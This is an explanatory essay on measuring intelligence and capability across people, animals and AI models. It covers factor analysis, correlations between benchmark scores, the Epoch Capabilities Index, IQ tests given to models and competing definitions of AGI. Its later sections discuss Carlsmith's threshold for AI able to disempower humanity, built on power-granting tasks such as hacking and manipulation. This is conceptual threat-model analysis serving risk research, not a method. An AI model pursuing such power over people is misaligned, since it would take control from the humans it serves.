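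Still, learning from a culture takes intelligence. Families have raised chimpanzees at home, surrounded by human language and tools, but none of the chimpanzees learned to use them as well as human adults do. Something about individual human minds lets people learn from others so well, and the gap between children and apes on Herrmann's social tasks may be an early sign of it. Carlsmith includes communicating and cooperating in the loose group of abilities he calls intelligence, and says that people use these abilities together with inherited culture and technology.

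If this is right, humans gained control through a large lead in a few abilities that let knowledge accumulate, not by moving a certain distance up a general scale. That lead took hundreds of thousands of years to turn into power. An AI system might not need that long. Carlsmith points out that non-human agents could also form groups and create technology, and today's language models start with much of what humanity has written down.

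## What correlations between test scores show in people and in AI models

There is much better evidence for ranking people by intelligence than for ranking species. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers have found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests. Spearman thought that all the tests partly measure one thing, which he called general intelligence, or *g*. AI models' scores on different benchmarks are also correlated, even more strongly than people's test scores are. These correlations do not by themselves show that models have a *g* of their own, or that it belongs on the same scale as ours.

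### From a table of correlations to one number

Suppose several hundred people take four tests, and their scores have the correlations below. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that knowing one score doesn't improve the prediction of the other. The numbers are invented and more regular than real data usually are.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
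|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

In Spearman's theory, each test measures *g* to some degree, called its loading, plus something that no other test measures. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so an analyst can calculate the loadings from the correlations in the table. The square of the vocabulary loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. The product of the arithmetic and memory loadings is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which matches the correlation between those tests in the table.

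The square of a test's loading is the share of the differences in its scores that *g* accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64%, 49% and 36%, which average 57.5%. To estimate a person's *g*, the analyst adds up their four scores, giving vocabulary the most weight.

Factor analysis therefore aggregates test scores using weights derived from the data. This partly addresses the complaint that somebody has to choose the weights, although somebody still has to choose the tests and the people who take them.

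Real tables never fit this well, so a computer finds the loadings that fit best, and the analyst decides whether the leftover correlations justify a second factor. Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which also counts variation specific to a single test. For the table above, the first component would account for about 67% of the variation instead of 57.5%, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

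### What *g* explains in people

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores. When psychologists extract *g* from two separately designed sets of tests, the two versions correlate above 0.95. So the choice of tests makes little difference to how people rank, as long as the tests are varied.

Scores on *g* also predict people's health and how well they do in education and at work. Psychologists disagree about how well the scores predict job performance. For decades the usual estimate was a correlation of about 0.5, but Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for flaws in their data, and estimated the correlation at about 0.31.

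Even closely related tests leave many pairs of people hard to rank. Astral Codex Ten gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and maths scores on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, and 0.76 between the strength of people's left and right hands. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that whichever of two random people is better at maths has about a 76% chance of also being better at the verbal test. In the other quarter of pairs, each person is ahead on one test, so dominance can't rank them, although a general factor still will, by weighting the tests.

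A general factor in test scores doesn't require a general ability, as Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed in 1916. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, unrelated elements, all equally important, and each test uses a random selection of them. If vocabulary uses 81% of the elements, arithmetic 64%, puzzles 49% and memory 36%, the overlaps between tests produce the correlations in the table. An analyst would extract the same *g*, with the same loadings, even though this mind has no general ability.

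Two newer theories also explain the correlations without a single cause. According to mutualism, abilities start out separate and then help each other grow, as when a child with a large vocabulary learns more from a maths book. According to process overlap theory, different tests share a few processes, such as controlling attention, and a weakness in one of these lowers many scores. Scott Alexander lists everyday causes as well: good schooling, childhood nutrition, exposure to lead and the effects of old age.

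*g* can still be a useful summary, just as a pupil's average mark can rank them in the class without causing their marks. But the reason people's scores correlate matters when we apply the scale to a new group. If the reason is schooling, health and shared attention, there is little reason to expect the same pattern in an octopus or a language model, where all of those causes may be absent.

### One large factor in AI scores

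Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI by analyzing models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyze people's test scores. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found that every pair of 12 tests was positively correlated across 591 models, with an average correlation of 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) report similar results for newer models.

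| Study | Models analysed | Benchmarks | Variation explained by first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares are higher than in people, though the studies used different methods and Krakauer's sample is very small. A few models also appear more than once among Zhu's 96 entries, at different effort settings.

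The number of further factors depends on when the analyst stops extracting them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that tested 29 models and found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu mentions another study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that found eight. Zhu used a strict rule that keeps a factor only if it captures more variation than a factor from random numbers would. The first factor passed easily, but the second fell well short.

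When researchers do look at a second dimension, it separates different kinds of work. Krakauer's second component accounted for 7% of the variation, with school arithmetic and short programming tasks at one end and competition maths and graduate-level science at the other. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI found a second dimension, which it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it, being relatively good at long computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and maths.

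Zhu also tested whether the extra dimensions help with prediction. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as preparing professional documents or handling a bank's customers. Zhu predicted the models' scores on each of these four from their scores on the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The gain disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. One number therefore captures most of how these models differ, and the extra dimensions may add a little.

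Krakauer thinks AI models are becoming more specialised. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from late 2024 on. But only four of the later models had complete results, too few to support a trend.

Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing the component mostly explains this result. If five scores count equally toward that component, what remains of them must add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one must be below it on another. This alone gives an average correlation of −0.25, so the negative correlations are weak evidence that models trade one ability for another.

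Part of the first factor reflects progress over time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises all the correlations. When Krakauer adjusted each score for the model's release date, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the study had so few models that the true drop could be anywhere from zero to over 30 points. A large common factor remains in both studies, so among models released at about the same time, those that are good at one task still tend to be good at many others.

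### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known single scale for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is based on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed to deal with gaps in the data. Old models never took the newest tests and developers rarely run new models on the oldest ones, so nobody can simply average the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* and *Included benchmarks* describe how the index gets around this:

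1. Epoch collects scores for 264 models on 59 benchmarks, from its own tests, public leaderboards and developers' reports.
2. It rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores zero. On a test with four options per question, 25% becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 50%. If a benchmark is known to contain faulty questions, Epoch also lowers the score that counts as full marks.
3. It takes each model's best score on each benchmark and drops models with too few useful results.
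4. It assumes that every model has one level of capability, and that every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope says how sharply the benchmark separates models near its level of difficulty.
5. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores.
6. Epoch stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 150.

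The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two models can be compared even if they have no test in common, provided other models link their tests. If model A took only an easy exam and model B only a hard one, the models that took both show how much harder the second exam is.

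In November 2026 *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The formula gives Astra an expected score of 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 169. Fable 5.2's expected score would be 60% if that benchmark had the gentle slope (0.08) of WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and 74% if it had the steeper slope (0.21) of the puzzle test ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of about 145, so the formula gives both models expected scores above 99% on it, and the five-point gap between them would hardly show.

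According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a five-point gain when the index launched roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of software tasks that a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

According to Epoch, the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but the steps are equal only because of the shape of the curve in the formula. Someone could stretch the top of the scale, bend the curve to match, and fit the same scores equally well. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Neither scale has a real zero, so a score that is 10% higher doesn't mean 10% more capability.

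The order of the models is more trustworthy than the gaps between their scores, but it also depends on the benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate versions of the index for maths and software engineering. Astra beat the older Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in maths, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The overall order therefore depends on how much each subject counts.

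Astra's overall score was 166 in that comparison and 169 by November. Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results are added, so a model's score can change even if the model stays the same.

### Why a ranking of models doesn't include people

The index ranks models against each other, which doesn't imply that humans have a place on it, such as 140 or 180. The invented scores below show why.

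| | Science exam | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 20 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 30 | 80 |
| Person 3 | 40 | 90 |
| Model 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 30 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 40 |

Scores on the two tests correlate perfectly among the three people and among the three models, so one number can rank the members of each group. But every model beats every person on the exam and loses to every person on the puzzles, so neither dominates the other in any of the nine pairs of a person and a model. Across all six, the correlation between the tests is −0.76. As with animal species, a strong general factor within each group doesn't mean that one scale can rank both groups together.

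Real systems showed a similar pattern in early 2026. Leading models scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which people could solve. But they scored around 90% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In the original study, skilled people from other fields got only about 34% of these questions right, even with internet access. Epoch's formula can't describe both results, because a test-taker with a higher $C$ always has the higher expected score, and a person would need a higher $C$ than the models on the games but a lower one on the science questions.

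GPT-6 Astra's later success on the games, at least in its special setup, narrowed that particular mismatch. If a model beats people on every benchmark in a set, it ranks above them on that set. But that ranking follows from the individual comparisons, and the correlations among models add nothing to the argument.

The correlations between AI models' scores have causes that don't apply to people. Krakauer points out that most language models use the same basic design and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Companies build each model to improve on the last one, and they know which benchmarks customers and journalists will look at. If a company adds more maths, code and science to its training data at the same time, scores on all three will rise together even if learning one subject doesn't help with the others. Bigger models also do better at most things. Zhu reports that when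 Kearns adjusted scores for model size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

The choice of benchmarks also strengthens the general factor. Most of them use tasks that can be presented as text or images and marked automatically. Epoch's list includes little about folding laundry, noticing that a friend is upset or learning a job over several months. Models might rank in a different order on those tasks, or all do too badly to be ranked.

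The choice of benchmark matters less than one might expect in Epoch AI's data. Epoch compared how 17 benchmarks order the models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. But Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, show that a model with a higher score on ARC-AGI doesn't necessarily do better on LMArena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Pleasing users and solving puzzles are different enough that we shouldn't expect a single number to measure both.

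The index is also limited as a guide to human level. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A score of 174 is the record among AI models, but how it compares with an employee has to be tested separately.

### IQ tests for machines

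A model can score higher than almost everyone on a test designed for people and still fail an easy question, so the test may not put both on one scale. In 2023, the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard IQ test. It scored 155, higher than 99.9% of the Americans in the sample used to set the test's norms. But it couldn't answer when Roivainen asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children.

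An IQ score shows how a person compares with other people. The average is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The test takes an hour or two and covers a tiny sample of what a mind can do. Psychologists can draw wider conclusions from it because they know how scores correlate with other abilities in people. Someone with a verbal IQ of 155 can certainly work out that Sebastian is the father. The same inference from score to ability failed for ChatGPT, and nobody had shown that these abilities correlate in a language model.

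Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues (2024) gave AI models parts of another standard IQ test and found a profile that would be very unusual in a person. Most of the models scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and even higher for working memory, but the models that could process images scored at or below the 10th percentile for reasoning about pictures. Newer models are much better with images, so the picture scores are out of date. Still, an average of these scores would have been misleading, because a person with an average IQ usually scores near average on each part.

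Models may also have seen the questions before. The journalist Maxim Lott regularly gives AI systems an IQ quiz that Mensa Norway publishes online and another that has never been on the internet. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the first, which would put a person in roughly the top 1%, and 116 on the second, roughly the top 15%. The quizzes may differ in difficulty, but familiarity probably explains some of the gap.

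Even if no questions have leaked, what a test measures can still be unclear. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, point out that a model can reach the same correct answer by reasoning, by remembering a similar question or by looking it up. People can do all three, but someone taking a supervised test can't search the web and hasn't read most of it. Repeating digits backwards tests human working memory well because people have to hold the digits in mind. A language model has the digits in its input the whole time, so its task is closer to copying from a page.

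A test has what psychologists call measurement invariance across two groups if people with the same level of the ability have the same chance of getting each question right, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores can reflect unequal abilities. Invariance can fail even between generations of people. Average scores among young Dutch men rose by about 20 points between the early 1950s and early 1980s, but few psychologists believe that their intelligence in general rose by that much. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) examined several sets of results from different decades and found that the tests hadn't measured the same thing in the same way over time.

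There is less evidence comparing people with models. Sanne Peereboom and colleagues gave two established personality questionnaires to people and to several language models. People's answers grouped into the expected traits, but the models' answers did not, so a model's score for a trait such as honesty had no clear meaning. Ability tests may work better for models because they have right answers. Still, anyone who reports an IQ for a model has to show that the test works the same way for models as for people, and the score alone isn't evidence of that.

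Direct comparisons are still valid. If a model and a person take the same exam and the model gets more answers right, it is better at that exam. We need more evidence to conclude that the model has more of an underlying ability, and that it would therefore do better on tasks neither of them has tried.

### Defining AGI by a list of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) aims to make comparisons between AI and people more systematic. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures these abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most widely used classification of human mental abilities. The theory puts *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

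"A Definition of AGI" uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities to score AI in ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, maths, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each area is worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for maths and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from its experience as a person does.

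This profile is more informative than a single IQ score because it shows where a model is weak. It also specifies the human it compares the model with, a detail many claims about AGI leave out. A score of 100% would mean that the system at least matched that adult in all ten areas, which is close to dominance.

Below 100%, the total depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but there is no clear reason why hearing should count as much as reasoning. They acknowledge that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% but couldn't form new memories would have a kind of amnesia, which could severely limit it in many jobs. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give that system a zero, which seems too harsh given its many other abilities.

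Krakauer makes a different objection to the word "general". In psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. Correlations can't be calculated from a single model's list of scores. Hendrycks and colleagues use the theory of human intelligence as a checklist, so a high total would show that a model has a broad range of abilities, but not that it has anything like *g*.

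The checklist is more seriously limited by being based on differences between people. Factor analysis can only find abilities that vary among the people tested. Nearly every adult can cross a cluttered room, keep a goal in mind all day and tell a memory from something they have just made up. Test designers have little reason to include such skills because almost everyone would get full marks, but machines can lack some of them and still do very well on exams. The checklist could also leave out abilities that no person has, such as reading a thousand reports in a minute.

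Dhar and colleagues object to any fixed list of tasks because developers can learn to make models pass it and the tasks people care about change. They would measure a model's average performance over a broad range of tasks and how its success rate falls as the tasks get harder. This avoids treating intelligence as a hidden quantity. But the average still depends on how often each task appears in the range, so setting those frequencies amounts to choosing weights.

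Being well rounded by human standards is also different from being able to change the world. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves distinguish AGI from AI that could design and release a pandemic virus or carry out devastating cyberattacks. A system that can't hear would not be well rounded by human standards, but it could still do either of these things.

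## Counting only the tasks that give influence over the world

Carlsmith wants to know whether AI could take power away from people, so he considers only the tasks that bring power.

Carlsmith says an AI system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuading or manipulating people, and business, military and political strategy. These can be called influence tasks. The system can consist of many smaller systems working together, as long as they do the tasks with almost no human help.

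Carlsmith set this threshold low on purpose, so that any AI able to disempower humanity would have to meet it, and he accepts that some harmless systems will meet it too. He hasn't heard of a good threshold that separates dangerous systems from harmless ones exactly, and he doubts that one exists. He worries only about systems that also meet two other conditions. They must make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model must be good enough to represent what power over people would make possible. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, makes plans, but its model covers only the Go board.

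He reserves the word "intelligence" for mental abilities such as planning and learning, so he does not apply it to advanced capability or to achieving objectives. He uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. A person's power can differ greatly from their ability, as with a brilliant recluse or a child who inherits a throne.

Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise, partly because the tasks that bring power change with society and technology. In 1900, for example, there were no computers to hack. If AI tools eventually find and fix nearly every security flaw, hacking will bring much less power than it does now. A system whose only great strength was hacking would then no longer count as having advanced capability, even though the system itself had not changed.

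### How other definitions compare

Bostrom's book has a similar list of six "cognitive superpowers": improving AI, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI that is good enough at one of these tasks has the matching superpower, and a full superintelligence would have all six. Bostrom thought one superpower might lead to the others, since an AI that excelled at improving AI could use that skill to become a better strategist or hacker.

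*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, includes far more tasks. It defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together reach human level at virtually all tasks and go well beyond it at some. Most tasks, such as choosing lunch from a menu, give nobody any influence over the world.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), grades AI systems by performance instead of setting a single threshold, and separately labels them narrow or general. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system is at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A general system's grade is the level it reaches on most mental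 tasks. The paper rates the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging AGI", although other researchers had already argued that the same chatbots were AGI because they could do so many things. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than the world's top scientists, is rated "superhuman narrow AI".

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality instead of the two in DeepMind's scheme. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) supports separating generality from performance, but notes that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that DeepMind has no fixed procedure for revising the levels. A system's grade could therefore change if someone chose a different set of tests.

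Goldfeder and colleagues object to grading systems on what they can already do, because the list of tests would never end. They propose measuring how fast a system learns instead, and call this "superhuman adaptable intelligence". This measure also needs a list of tasks, since a system might learn a new language in a minute but never learn to run a meeting. The paper is inconsistent about which tasks belong on the list. Its abstract covers "anything important that we can do", while its formal definition covers any task humans can do. It mentions economic value and agreement within society as possible tests of which other tasks are useful, and influence over the world would be another.

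These definitions can classify the same system very differently. Suppose an AI is better than any human at scientific research, engineering and hacking. It is slightly better than the median professional at most other mental tasks, including strategy and persuasion, and hopeless at a few.

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on the invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's advanced capability | Beating the best humans on a set of tasks that brings significant power | Yes, if its three best tasks bring enough power |
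| Bostrom's superpowers | Excelling at one or more of six tasks | Probably has two or three of the six |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains of interest | No |
| AI Impacts' superhuman AI | Human level at virtually all tasks, and well beyond it at some | No, if human level means the best human at each task |
| DeepMind's levels of AGI | A minimum level on most mental tasks | "Competent AGI", the second of five levels |
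| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Learning to beat humans at any human task, and learning other useful tasks | Unknown until someone tests how it learns |

A system that could design new weapons and break into almost any network would get a modest overall grade on DeepMind's scale, because influence tasks are a small share of all mental tasks. Someone who saw only that grade would miss these abilities, but they would show up in the full mixture of levels, which Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish.

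### Better than whom?

Morris and colleagues point out that common definitions of AGI don't specify which tasks to count or which people to compare a system with. The choice of people can move a system from the bottom of a scale to near the top. Suppose one adult in a hundred knows how to break into a computer network, and an AI does it better than 30% of those people. The AI is then better than 99.3% of all adults, which would make it a "virtuoso" on Morris and colleagues' scale. But they compare systems only with people who have the skill, so the AI falls below "competent".

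They don't always follow that rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but most people can't draw well. It might have rated much lower if they had compared it with professional illustrators.

A later DeepMind paper uses a broader group. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing AI on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They think a system that beat the median person on all ten would probably do well in many real situations.

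Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The true share is higher because people's abilities are correlated, but most people are still below the median on at least one. A system above the median on all ten would be more well-rounded than a typical person.

AI Impacts compares machines with all of humanity, which includes the best surgeon, the best violinist and the best tax lawyer. Under this standard, a machine reaches human level only if it matches the best human at every task, which no single person can do.

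In Carlsmith's definition, "the best humans" could mean individuals or teams. For engineering, individuals are too easy to beat, because nobody can design a whole airliner alone. An AI that designed a mediocre airliner would outperform every individual engineer, but not Boeing. To judge who would win a contest for power, we have to compare the AI with companies, armies and governments, which are much harder to beat than any of their members.

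People also use tools, so Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with the realistic alternative, a driver who has modern safety equipment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor go further and compare AI with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

If those people have the same AI, it can hardly ever beat them. A chess player can match a good chess program by playing the moves the same program suggests, so by this standard chess programs aren't superhuman at chess, even though they easily beat people playing alone. The comparison is useful for finding out whether people still add anything, or whether a society full of AI tools could defend itself against a hostile AI. It is less useful when a system acts too fast for anyone to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such speed rarely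 matters and that where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep overall control.

### How fast, at what cost, and with what help?

Suppose an AI and the best engineer design equally good bridges. The AI takes an hour and costs $20,000 to run, while the engineer takes two weeks and costs $10,000. A town that has just lost its only bridge would choose the AI, and a town with a small budget would choose the engineer.

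Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed alongside accuracy, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Carlsmith says that if he wanted a more precise threshold, he would choose the point where machines alone can do roughly any task both better and more cheaply than human workers. The bridge-designing AI would fall short of that threshold on both quality and cost.

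It is also unclear which costs to include. AI Impacts counts the labour of the person doing a task but not the expense of keeping the whole human species alive. The equivalent for a machine would be to count the cost of running it but not of training it. If a company spends $1 billion on training and $10 on each task, the full cost per task is $1,010 over a million tasks but only $11 over a billion. With training included, the same system could cost far more or far less than a person, depending on how many tasks it does.

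Another decision is whether to judge one system or many together. In his essay on The Technium, Kelly notes that machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything. He expects the same of AI. Even if he is right, AI could still become superhuman by AI Impacts' definition, which applies to a set of systems taken together.

A set of specialist systems may have little influence if nothing coordinates them. A protein program at one company and a hacking program at another don't form a single powerful agent, however good each one is. Carlsmith avoids this problem by requiring that the systems be able to do the whole task together.

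Burnell and colleagues would test an AI together with whatever tools its developers build in, partly because outsiders often can't separate the two. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. That is a reasonable objection to measuring intelligence this way, but it matters much less for measuring influence. If an AI steals a hospital's records, the harm is the same whether the skill was in the model or in its tools.

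### Some tasks or all of them?

Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a general system must pass. They expect a very high percentage but not 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others. Carlsmith requires only "some set" of tasks, without saying how large the set must be. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, but that ability doesn't on its own give anyone much power over other people.

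How finely we divide a task also matters. Suppose a research project has ten steps that each take a person a month, and an AI can do nine of them instantly but can't do the tenth. If each step counts as a task, the AI is superhuman at 90% of them, but if the whole project counts as one task, the AI can't do it, because a person still has to spend a month on the last step. With that person's help, though, the project takes one month instead of ten. The AI could therefore give its owner a great deal of influence long before it met Carlsmith's definition, which requires nearly full automation.

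### What this approach gains

If we count only tasks that give influence over the world, a squirrel's better memory for where food is buried doesn't affect whether an AI is superhuman, because remembering where thousands of pieces of food are buried gives nobody influence over modern society. The same is true of skills suited to the deep sea, to electric fields in water, and to most of the other strange environments that critics of a single scale bring up.

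Counting only the tasks that give influence over the world also removes the need for an overall score. If an AI beats the best humans at every one of these tasks, it ranks above them however the tasks are weighted. If it beats them at only some, we have to judge whether those are enough for significant power, but we don't have to rank the AI on a single scale with people and octopuses.

Abilities that aren't on the list still count when an influence task requires them. If running a military campaign means keeping track of thousands of locations, an AI with a poor memory will run campaigns badly and score lower, without anyone having to decide how much weight to give memory. This works only if the test includes whole campaigns, not just exam questions about strategy.

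But someone still has to choose the tasks, and leaving a task out gives it a weight of zero. Carlsmith and Bostrom chose different lists. An AI that was superb at running companies and bad at everything else would have Bostrom's economic superpower. Whether it also had Carlsmith's "advanced capability" would depend on how much of running a company counts as "business strategy" and how much power that brings.

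The reply is that these choices can be checked against evidence. Historians can study how much influence generals, inventors and propagandists have had, and security researchers can estimate how much damage a hacker could do. There is no comparable way to find out how much chess or music should count towards intelligence.

Counting only the tasks that give influence over the world helps, but power comes in different kinds too. A billionaire, a general and a religious leader can each do things that the others can't, and there is no agreed way to rank them. We therefore still have a weighting problem, but now it is about kinds of power instead of kinds of intelligence. This problem is easier because Carlsmith's definition requires only a threshold. We can see that the billionaire and the general both have a lot of power without ranking one above the other.

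### Is "intelligence brings power" true by definition?

Carlsmith's list is open-ended, so people could add to it whatever turns out to bring power. AI systems that did well on the list would then always be powerful, but only because of how people had chosen what to put on it.

Magnus Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, finds a similar problem in the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. If intelligence means thinking ability, he argues, the claim is false, because a clever person without arms or legs couldn't escape from a lion. Humans also needed hands, speech and a culture that let them develop weapons. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, the claim becomes circular, because intelligence then includes the weapons and everything else that helps humans beat lions.

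In another essay, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding says people switch between these two meanings without noticing. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which makes it obvious that the most intelligent agents will shape the future. Then they apply that conclusion to a machine that is only better at thinking. Vinding argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Many machines already reach 15–40% of the highest efficiency that physics allows, so greater intelligence could double their efficiency at most once or twice.

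This thought experiment shows that thinking ability and the ability to achieve goals are different, at least at first. It is weaker evidence about what would happen later. People with an IQ of 200 would still be short of electricity the next morning, but they might be much better at building power stations. The limit on each machine's efficiency also doesn't limit the number of machines. Vinding accepts that growth could speed up, but he thinks existing technology and energy supplies would hold it back.

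In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, since physicists don't run the world.

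One way to avoid this result is to exclude whatever an agent owns. Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton – The Definition of Intelligence*, quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. A forum discussion, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, raises the case of someone who receives a billion dollars and can then achieve many more goals but is no cleverer. One participant answers that the Legg-Hutter score correctly excludes the money, because an agent brings only its reasoning from one environment to the next. Stalin would do much worse on such a test than he did in Moscow in 1945, because he would enter each new environment without the Soviet state.

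Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reply in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the past 30 years and chimpanzees have won none. They argue that something about human brains explains this, however people define intelligence. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the word refers to nothing, but it doesn't fully answer Vinding, who agrees that the brain was necessary but says it wasn't sufficient. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) proposes keeping "intelligence" for an individual's mental capacity and using "techne" for the wider ability to solve problems with technology and other help.

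Carlsmith's definitions mostly avoid circularity because he keeps intelligence, advanced capability and power apart. Advanced capability and power are still partly linked by definition, since he picks the tasks for the power they bring. But several claims remain that could be false. Developers might never build a system that beats the best humans at these tasks. A system that got better at planning and learning might not get much better at persuasion. And the tasks might bring far less power than a system would need to disempower humanity, as Carlsmith warns about the weaker systems that meet his definition.

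Forecasters can test these claims only if they fix the list of tasks in advance and measure performance separately from power. For example, they could measure how often an AI breaks into a practice network, and separately measure how much real influence hackers gain. If they counted only break-ins that made the hacker powerful, they could never discover that hacking brings less power than they thought.

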